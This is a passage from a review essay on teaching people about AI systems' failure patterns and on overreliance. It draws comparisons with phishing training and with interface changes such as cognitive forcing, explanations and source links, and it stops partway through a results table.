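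One recent trial comes fairly close to this design. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a study of 480 students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. A computer randomly assigned each class to receive training in a five-step procedure for making career decisions, access to AI, both, or neither. All classes followed the same career-planning curriculum. The training took place over four weekly 45-minute sessions and covered steps such as reviewing the evidence and comparing alternatives. Students got full instructions at first and only a brief cue by the end.

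After the researchers withdrew the instructions, the two groups that had practised with AI received identical advice on ten problems. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained factual errors, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the values of the person in the problem or lacked necessary information. To count as relying appropriately, students had to respond to the advice suitably, reach a suitable judgement and explain why. This test is more demanding than counting how many wrong answers people accept.

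The August 2026 registration gives no results. Xiong registered the trial after it had finished, so readers can't confirm from a public record that the researchers chose their main outcomes in advance, although according to the entry they fixed the answer key in February. Dropout also differed between groups. In one of the assessments of AI advice, 114 of the 120 students who had learned the procedure with AI took part, compared with 103 of the 120 who had only used AI. The delayed test measured how well students made decisions without AI, so a good result wouldn't show that they were still handling AI advice better.

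## Does it help to teach where a particular system fails?

Teaching people which tasks a particular system often gets wrong can help them predict its failures. But there is no good evidence yet that it leads them to accept fewer wrong answers from a chatbot. The lessons also go out of date when the system changes, and users may not notice the change.

In principle, lessons about where a particular system fails should do more than general lessons to help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because they give people a reason to doubt some answers and not others.

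### How researchers find and teach failure patterns

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for teaching users about the failures of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers give a model many questions with known answers and collect the ones it gets wrong. They group similar questions, usually with software, and describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable". They turn each description into advice, such as not to use the model for such equations, and teach it with practice questions and feedback. Finally, they test whether users make better decisions.

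Teaching users where a system fails can go wrong at several steps. The model's errors may be too scattered to group, the description of a group may be inaccurate, or users may apply an accurate description to the wrong questions. The test used to evaluate the lesson may also measure something the lesson couldn't have improved.

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a group is worth teaching:

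coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, so the model is wrong a third of the time.

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A user who accepts every answer makes 900 correct decisions. The table shows what happens if the user instead rejects every answer in one group and accepts the rest. The groups can overlap.

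| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several steps | 80 | 520 | 80% | 0.15 | 460 |
| Unit conversions | 30 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 920 |
| Roman numerals | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.0 | 902 |

Most of the assistant's errors are on multi-step questions, but teaching users this pattern is of little use because the assistant gets most of these questions right. Unit conversions account for fewer errors, but a user who learns to reject the assistant's answers to them loses only ten right answers. This user has a d′ of about 1.8, compared with about 0.6 for someone who rejects the answers to all multi-step questions. The Roman numeral pattern is as reliable as the unit conversion pattern, but it comes up too rarely to be worth much time.

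The error ratio can also be used to decide when to reject every answer in a group. For multi-step questions, this makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 6.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For unit conversions, it only has to do more than a third as much. Stringham and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5, but note that 0.33 might deserve attention in medical diagnosis. Groups with even lower ratios can be worth teaching users about if they check doubtful answers instead of rejecting them, since the only harm in checking a right answer is lost time.

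### Early experiments

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the effect of giving people accurate descriptions of an AI's weaknesses. The 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and the rest had both the AI and the descriptions. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% and 20% of items in two weak groups, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The relevant description appeared beside each item from a weak group, so participants didn't have to remember a lesson or decide when it applied.

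People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. They did no better at classifying satellite images, which people working alone got right about 90% of the time. But this comparison combines the benefits of the AI and the descriptions. People given both were not significantly more accurate overall than people given only the AI in any of the three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing better reliance across all three.

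The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. With the fake reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on the groups where the AI was weak. This is surprising, because each review was either genuine or fake, so people could have got seven of the ten flagged reviews right by reversing the AI's verdict. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

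Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the whole process. In earlier work they describe, people had to put an AI's failure patterns into words themselves, and only half did so accurately. This time, software found groups of questions on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In the lesson, participants answered a sample question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the description of the group the question came from. They later repeated the lessons on questions they had got wrong.

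The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
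| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lesson significantly improved accuracy with traffic lights, but this isn't clear evidence that it reduced overreliance. People used the AI's answer more often after the lesson (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%), so part of the benefit may have come from accepting more right answers. It is also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions, and its accuracy was 80.4%. The difference from the lesson group's 82.6% could be chance.

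The lesson made no difference with the language model. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 had far more knowledge than the participants and its explanations sometimes already indicated uncertainty. Participants also could do little with a warning, since they got only about half the questions right on their own.

### Why the lesson failed with a language model

Stringham and colleagues tried to find out which step of the process had gone wrong. They first checked whether language models have failure patterns at all. They defined groups by existing labels, such as exam subjects or the skills needed for school maths problems, rather than asking software to find them. They counted a group as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

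| Model and questions | Teachable groups | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths exam questions | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, health exam questions | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths problems | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school maths problems | 1 | 11.2% |

So patterns existed, but some were more useful to teach than others. With the maths exam questions, every subject passed the cutoff, so the best lesson would have been not to use GPT-3.5 for maths. A lesson is also limited by the share of errors its pattern covers. Users of GPT-4o who learned its one pattern perfectly and avoided every problem that matched it would still face almost 89% of its errors.

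The researchers then tested four automatic methods of describing the known patterns. Another AI model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those that scored 3 often left out something important.

Giving GPT-4o the questions a model got wrong and asking what they had in common produced average scores from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions, while Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. A poor description can lead users to check the wrong things. For example, one description of a group of problems about multiplying and dividing fractions referred to fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction".

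These scores measure only how well a method recovered known patterns, not how many false ones it also produced. A method with a high score could therefore still generate a lesson that makes people reject many right answers.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that the lesson with GPT-3.5 may have failed because the descriptions were poor. But when they taught the same descriptions in their own user study, participants seemed to get better at predicting GPT-3.5's failures. If that result is sound, the descriptions were of some use, and part of the problem must be that predicting an error doesn't always lead people to give a better answer.

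### Learning to predict a model's failures

In the user study, 20 participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned about the AI's strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Eighteen did better the second time. The average improvement was large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

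The gains were uneven across subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but it fell for anatomy, statistics, machine learning and moral scenarios. For moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, because participants expected the AI to fail on 16 of these questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. They had learned that the AI was good at sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think they applied this to moral questions. Teaching people what a system does well can therefore cause overreliance if they apply the lesson too broadly.

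The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice. This probably doesn't explain most of it, since participants got no feedback on their first attempt. The scoring is a bigger concern. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Participants never did so before the lesson, when they hadn't seen any descriptions, but did 63% of the time afterwards. If these questions counted towards the overall score, they alone would have raised it by about 16 points (0.63 × 5/20), roughly as much as the whole average improvement.

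The participants were also an unusual group, made up of doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whose questions the researchers could answer in person. The researchers recruited them after a pilot with six paid online workers, only two of whom gave answers that convinced the researchers they had understood the task. A company that put the same lesson in an app would probably get weaker results.

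Most importantly, participants never saw an answer from the AI. They predicted whether it would fail, which is close to what Blanchard and colleagues call scepticism, but they didn't have to check an answer or decide whether to accept it. Stringham and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that people may correctly distrust an AI but be unable to solve the problem themselves. That is a good reason to measure prediction separately, but it doesn't show that reliance improves too, and the earlier trial with the same questions and descriptions found no gain in final accuracy.

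### When the model changes

An update to the system can make a good lesson harmful. Suppose the imaginary assistant's developer fixes its unit conversions, so that it now gets 39 out of 40 right. Users who still follow the old lesson will reject 39 right answers to avoid one wrong one. If the update also introduced errors in date calculations, these users will have no reason to look for them.

Updates can also cause problems for users who were never taught where a system fails. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), users learn from experience which tasks they can trust an AI with, so developers should try to keep updates compatible with those expectations. Even if an update raises average accuracy, users may keep trusting the AI with tasks that the new version gets wrong.

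Users may not realise that they need to relearn anything. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 people search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. For each search, the website randomly used either a facial recognition model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it hadn't.

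Participants missed the change even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one only 20. But the task was hard because nearly every search used a different portrait, so they could rarely compare the two models on the same one. Someone who asks a chatbot similar questions every day might be more likely to notice a change.

Telling users about an update may not be enough either. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification site to compare the two models, this time knowing which was which. The users formed conflicting theories about them. Some thought the new model matched facial features better, while another thought the old one took more features into account. At least one believed the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

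Developers could repeat the process for each new version. Software can do much of this, but it needs questions with known answers that resemble what people ask. Users would then have to learn the new patterns and forget the old ones. Cabrera and colleagues propose sending new descriptions with each update. This would be easier if the descriptions appeared beside the relevant answers, as they did in their experiment. An employer that controls when its staff move to a new version could also train them then, but someone who uses a chatbot app at home usually has no such arrangement.

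Lessons would stay useful longer if different models made the same mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so surprise events probably don't fully explain the similarity between models.

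*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker but still substantial correlation when models judged which of two AI answers was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between leading models and less accurate ones that anyone can download. If this holds for other tasks, a lesson about one company's best model might partly apply to a rival's, but a lesson based on a weaker model would be a poor guide to a stronger one. Shared errors aren't always teachable, though, because the questions two models both get wrong may have nothing in common that a user would recognise.

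### Do stronger models still fail in patterns?

No trial from 2026 appears to have taught people the failure patterns of a current model, so the evidence is indirect. In the school maths comparison, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups and GPT-4o had one, which might suggest that patterns disappear as models improve. Fewer patterns would make the lesson easier to remember but less useful, because it would cover a smaller share of the errors. Both models are far behind current ones, which would probably make few mistakes on such problems.

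But the drop from five groups to one partly reflects the fixed cutoff. As a model improves, fewer groups will reach an error ratio of 0.5, even if its errors are just as concentrated. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time overall but 10% of the time on questions about tax deadlines. The error ratio for those questions is only 0.11, even though the model gets them wrong ten times as often as it does questions overall. It would be sensible to tell users to check its answers about tax deadlines, but not to avoid using it for them, since it is right nine times out of ten. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that highly accurate models may need a lower threshold. They also left out one maths skill on which accuracy was 0%, so the count of one may be slightly too low.

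Finding the remaining patterns may be harder than counting them. None of the methods Stringham and colleagues tried averaged a score of at least 4 for describing GPT-4o's single pattern. However, they found no general link between the number of patterns a model had and how well the methods described them, so this result may be weak evidence about stronger models.

Another possibility is that the errors of stronger models become more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

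error = bias² + variance

Bias is error from repeatedly giving the same wrong answer, and variance is error from giving different answers on different attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of total error. It rose when models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

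*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) argues that this measure is misleading. If a model answers every question correctly on eight of nine attempts, its most common answer is always right, so the formula counts all its errors as variance and gives it the maximum incoherence score. A model that gives the same wrong answer on eight of nine attempts scores about 0.125. Scores can therefore rise just because a model has become more accurate.

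Even if errors become less consistent, it may still be possible to teach users where to expect them. Hägele and colleagues measured variation between attempts at the same question, not how errors are spread across topics. A model might get any given tax question right on some attempts and wrong on others, but still be much less reliable on tax than on history. A lesson could teach users that tax answers need checking, though it couldn't teach them which attempts will go wrong.

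Inconsistent errors may also be easier to catch, because asking the question again can produce a different answer. Advice to ask twice doesn't depend on a list of weak topics, so it might remain useful after a model update more often than a lesson on failure patterns would. But it wouldn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

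## Why does knowing about errors often fail to change behaviour?

Knowing that an AI system makes mistakes helps only if people check its answers, notice the errors and find better answers. They can fail at each step for reasons that have little to do with being unaware that the system makes mistakes. Teaching can correct users' ideas of how often or where a system fails and show them how to check its answers, but it can't give them more time, and it does little about errors they lack the knowledge to correct.

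### Checking takes time and usually finds nothing

People who don't check AI output may be making a sensible choice. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes this argument about security advice, which takes effort from everyone who follows it but helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

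Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of 180 million internet users. At the minimum wage, that equals less than three minutes of a user's time per year. The estimate covers only direct losses, and an average over all internet users is a poor guide to the risk at a hospital, where one stolen password can do far more damage. But weighing the effort a precaution takes against the harm it prevents applies to AI as well.

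A hypothetical worker gets 100 answers a month from an AI assistant, two of them wrong. Checking an answer takes three minutes and always reveals any error. A wrong answer that goes unchecked takes an hour to fix.

| What the worker checks | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 answers | 300 | 120 | 180 lost |
| Only the 10 answers on a topic where the assistant often fails, including both errors | 30 | 120 | 90 gained |

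Here, checking everything wastes three hours, but it would be worthwhile if each error took up five hours instead of one. A general warning changes none of these figures for someone who already knows that AI makes mistakes, whereas a lesson on failure patterns could move the worker from the second row to the third. But if a client bears the consequences of the errors, the worker spends the 30 minutes and the client saves the 120. Teaching can't change that, though an employer could set aside time for checking.

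Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a mathematical model to work out when checking pays. Longer checks find more errors, but with diminishing returns. Checking is worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above a threshold:

threshold = average time needed to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing one in time)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, checking saves time on average only if the system's error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. In this example, a worker who thinks the system errs ten times less often than it does can lose up to 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, compared with at most about 7 minutes for one who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does.

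So teaching people a system's true error rate on their kind of work could be useful, especially if they overestimate its reliability. They can hardly learn this rate from experience. In Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 answers and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold.

Users' own explanations fit the argument that people skip checking because of the effort it takes. Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they used AI to be quick and that checking was an extra step. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

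*The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students and professionals in Pakistan. About 94% had come across AI output that turned out to be false, yet 59% said they usually didn't verify AI output before using it. Half would put speed first even at some risk. Medical students were the most likely to skip checking (74%, compared with 56% of physicians), although physicians were more likely never to have heard that AI can invent references (51%, compared with 41% of students). Respondents with formal research training didn't check significantly more often than those without it.

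These figures are rough because the researchers recruited people through social media and the answer option for not checking also mentioned saving time and effort. They suggest that awareness alone doesn't determine who checks. But 40% of all respondents had never heard of invented references, so those people still had something to learn.

### People miss rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half the images contained one, but 40% when a tenth did.

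Telling people how rare the targets are doesn't remove the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because extra votes make a group less accurate when each member is wrong more often than right.

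*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes two reasons why searchers miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. They look at fewer objects, and they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Requiring stronger evidence is partly sensible, since most suspicions will be unfounded if errors are rare. It becomes a problem when missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

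The effect also occurs with email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because a better filter makes the remaining attacks rarer and therefore harder for people to catch.

As AI systems improve, users could likewise miss a larger share of errors, but they would usually still be better off because they would miss far fewer in total. If the visual search figures applied to AI answers, people would miss 21 of the 50 errors in 100 answers from a poor system, and 6 of the 10 errors in 100 answers from a better one. This effect also means that trials in which half the answers are wrong, such as those by Palod and colleagues and by Puppart and Aru, probably overstate the share of errors people catch in everyday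 use. Laboratory studies of phishing can have the same flaw. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges it in its own study, which used equal numbers of genuine and fake emails.

Practice can partly counteract the prevalence effect. In a field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images that came with feedback into ordinary work, where 20% of the cells were always cancerous. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up half of the feedback images instead of 20%. Misses and false alarms became more evenly balanced, which suggests that the feedback mainly shifted the workers' criterion for calling a cell cancerous. The feedback continued throughout the work, so a single course might not have the same effect. General professional training may not help much either. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst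 forensic science trainees* found no significant difference between trainees and novices in how often they missed targets.

### Accuracy is seldom the main task

People usually ask a chatbot for help because they want to finish something, and Blanchard and colleagues note that users seldom consider whether a claim is true unless prompted. Grant Ho, who led the trial at UC San Diego Health, similarly says in the University of Chicago's *new study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that employees treat security as a secondary goal. That makes it unsurprising that many closed the training page at once.

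This helps explain why people can do well in a lesson on AI errors and then carry on as before. During the lesson their task is to find errors, but at work they are trying to finish something else, such as a report due at noon.

People may also put in less effort when their only task is to be accurate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Yet they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so reducing their trust in the AI would have been the wrong remedy.

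A course could teach a routine for a particular moment, such as opening every reference before sending a document. People would then not have to remember to be suspicious while thinking about something else, but they would still be tempted to skip the routine when in a hurry.

### Wrong answers can look like right ones

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models often state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked results that looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That strategy misses errors that look plausible. Smaller errors are also harder to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts detected 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

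Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. But users may have noticed an error and left. Most conversations contained only one user message, and in longer ones the share of failures without a visible reaction fell to 50%. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, the models failed much less often, but the large majority of their failures still counted as invisible. No user read these new answers, so this result can't show whether people would have noticed the errors.

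Skilled users seem to react to a larger share of failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), the least fluent users didn't visibly react to 85.6% of failures, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent. But the most fluent users' conversations also failed more often (64% against 24%). Multiplying these figures gives a failure with no visible reaction in about 14% of the most fluent users' conversations and 21% of the least fluent users', a much smaller gap. The comparison may also be partly circular, because pushing back against the AI is one of the behaviours the paper associates with fluency.

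Teaching can help if a test would reveal the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A lesson could show supervisors which tests to run, but it would help less with career advice, which nobody can test in advance.

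People may fail to fully correct an error even when they can see it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a score of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was already marked right or wrong, so the teachers could see that the work deserved 8 in some cases and 2 in others. When it deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they were told a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they were told an AI had. The paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap with AI comes from a statistically adjusted comparison, while these averages differ by about 14%. When the work deserved 2, being told that the score came from an AI rather than a colleague made no significant difference. Most of the problem was therefore not specific to AI, and a lesson on how AI fails would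 probably not have solved it.

### Suspecting an error isn't enough

A person who correctly doubts an answer may have nothing better to replace it with, as the Estonian pupils found with their maths puzzles. Data pooled by Berger and colleagues suggest this is common. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47% of the time. Most of these tasks had two possible answers, so this was about as good as guessing.

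Cases that mislead an AI may therefore be hard for people too. Someone who suspected every wrong answer and then relied on their own judgment would still make many mistakes. However, the people in these datasets usually couldn't look anything up. Teaching can help where a reliable source exists but users don't know how to find or use it. Otherwise they need someone to ask, or knowledge of the subject, which a short course on AI can't provide.

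Studies of phishing also show the difference between suspicion and ability. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants discarded 66% of phishing emails and 22% of genuine ones. Those who were better at catching phishing tended to be worse at recognising genuine email (a correlation of −0.29). If people differed mainly in skill, those who did well on one kind of email should have done well on the other. Herley cites an earlier study by Anandpara and colleagues, which similarly concluded that phishing tests often measured fear instead of the ability to tell good sites from bad.

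### How similar are phishing and AI errors?

Busy people face similar demands in dealing with phishing and AI errors, so phishing trials are a reasonable guide to whether employees will pay attention to training and remember it when they need it, but a poorer guide to how well they could do if they did pay attention.

Lessons about phishing can fail to protect users because phishers adapt. Herley describes how users learned to distrust web addresses made up of numbers, so attackers registered names that looked almost like a bank's. When users learned to look for misspellings, attackers put the real company's address at the start of a longer one that they controlled. Each change required another lesson. Most AI errors aren't aimed at the user, so they don't change in response to what users learn. Sycophancy is a partial exception, because the error matches what the user already believes. A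 software update can also make a lesson obsolete.

People usually lose more by ignoring an AI's answers than by ignoring emails, so a lesson that only makes them suspicious might look successful in a phishing trial but do harm when they use an accurate chatbot.

However, AI errors can be easier to check than phishing sites. Reading a web address can reveal a fake site but, as Herley points out, never guarantees that a site is genuine. A lawyer who looks up a court judgment cited by a chatbot can see whether it exists and supports the claim. Teaching people to check could therefore help more with AI than with phishing, at least where sources exist and are quick to consult.

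### How the harm adds up

The harm from mistakes can also add up differently. An attacker may need only one employee's password to get into a company's network. If each of n employees clicks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 100 employees receive a phishing email and each has a 10% chance of clicking. If training lowers that chance by 1.7 percentage points, the reduction Ho and colleagues measured, it falls to 8.3%.

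| Number of people | Chance of at least one mistake, before and after training | Average number of mistakes, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 8.3% | 0.1 → 0.083 |
| 10 | 65% → 58% | 1 → 0.83 |
| 100 | 99.997% → 99.98% | 10 → 8.3 |

With 100 employees, the attacker is almost certain to succeed either way. To bring the chance of even one click below 50%, training would have to cut each person's click rate to about 0.7%, which is less than half the rate for the least successful email in the Californian trial.

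Now suppose that 100 employees each receive a wrong answer from an AI, and each one who accepts it makes a separate, equally harmful mistake. The same training would prevent 17% of the harm, so it could be worthwhile here even though it is worthless against the attacker.

Phishing and AI don't always differ in this way. A phishing email that steals money from individual accounts harms each victim separately, and a company can limit the damage from a single click. If 100 programmers accept insecure code from an AI, an attacker may need only one of the security holes.

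The 17% figure is also only an illustration. In the Californian trial, 14% of the control group failed, so the proportional reduction was closer to 12%. Nobody knows whether training on AI errors would have a similar effect.

Even if the 17% reduction is real, it would have to justify the time spent on training. A 15-minute lesson for 100 employees takes 25 working hours. Suppose each employee sees one wrong answer a month and would otherwise accept it 10% of the time. The lesson would then prevent 1.7 mistakes a month, or about 20 a year. If the effect lasted a year, the average mistake would have to waste more than about 75 minutes for the lesson to save time overall. If it lasted only a month, the average mistake would have to waste almost 15 hours, or more if the lesson also made people reject right answers.

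## Do changes to the system work better than teaching its users?

The most reliable changes to a system are those that don't depend on the user's judgment. Security keys, for example, protect people even when they fail to recognise a fake sign-in page. Most of the design changes that researchers have tried with AI do rely on the user's judgment, and their results are mixed. Making people think before they see the AI's answer and linking answers to sources both reduced overreliance in experiments, but explanations and confidence signals have sometimes increased it. Hardly anyone has compared teaching users with changing the design on the same AI task, so nobody knows which works better.

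### Sign-ins that don't depend on spotting a fake

Phishing training tries to stop people from typing their password into a fake site. A security key (a small device that plugs into a computer) or a passkey (its equivalent on a phone or laptop) can replace the password. When someone registers with a site, their device creates a pair of digital keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays hidden, even from the user. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the private key only if the browser is at the web address where the user registered. On a fake site with a similar address, the device finds no matching key and signs nothing. Even a completely deceived user has no reusable password to give away. Codes sent by text message lack this protection, because a deceived user can type one into the fake site and the attacker can use it seconds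 later.

Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Google had no comparison group, but no training programme has achieved a rate close to zero. Even with a key, an employee can pay a fake invoice or open an infected file, malicious software can take over an account after the user signs in, and attackers can trick users into giving up the password for any site that accepts one as a fallback.

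AI developers can copy this for only a few kinds of question, because most answers have nothing like a web address that shows whether they are genuine. For example, software can check that a court judgment exists before a chatbot cites it, or run tests on a program before anyone uses it. Someone still has to read the judgment to see whether it supports the claim.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that users have to think before they see or accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it before ChatGPT existed, using a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In the simpler designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.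 In the forcing designs, people had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or choose their own answer first.

When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the simpler designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People working without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

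Forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals (57%, compared with 56% for the simpler designs). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people followed about 67% of the right suggestions with forcing and 72% without it. This small loss cancelled most of the gain on wrong suggestions because right ones were three times as common.

Designers also worry that users dislike friction. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their data only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but not significantly less trustworthy or appealing. The main evidence for a trade-off is a correlation between liking or trusting a design more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. Still, real users can switch to a rival product that answers immediately, which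 participants in the 15-minute experiment couldn't do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest lighter friction, such as one extra click at a critical decision, which users might tolerate better.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Most early experiments found that adding explanations to an AI's answers left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. If so, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

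In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Sometimes it also highlighted its path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but had no clear effect in the small and medium ones. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

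The results support Herley's argument that people weigh the effort of a precaution against its benefit. They also show that design can make each check quicker, which teaching mostly can't. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path through a wall proves the answer wrong. A chatbot's explanation rarely contains such proof, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such an explanation can be persuasive and give users unjustified confidence.

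Task difficulty mattered a great deal in the mazes, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that researchers often leave it out when they measure reliance. People without expertise tend to rely on AI more as tasks become more complex, so a design that works on an easy task may fail on a hard one.

### Links to sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by a real language model. In the main experiment, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column gives the sensitivity that the acceptance rates imply.

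| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
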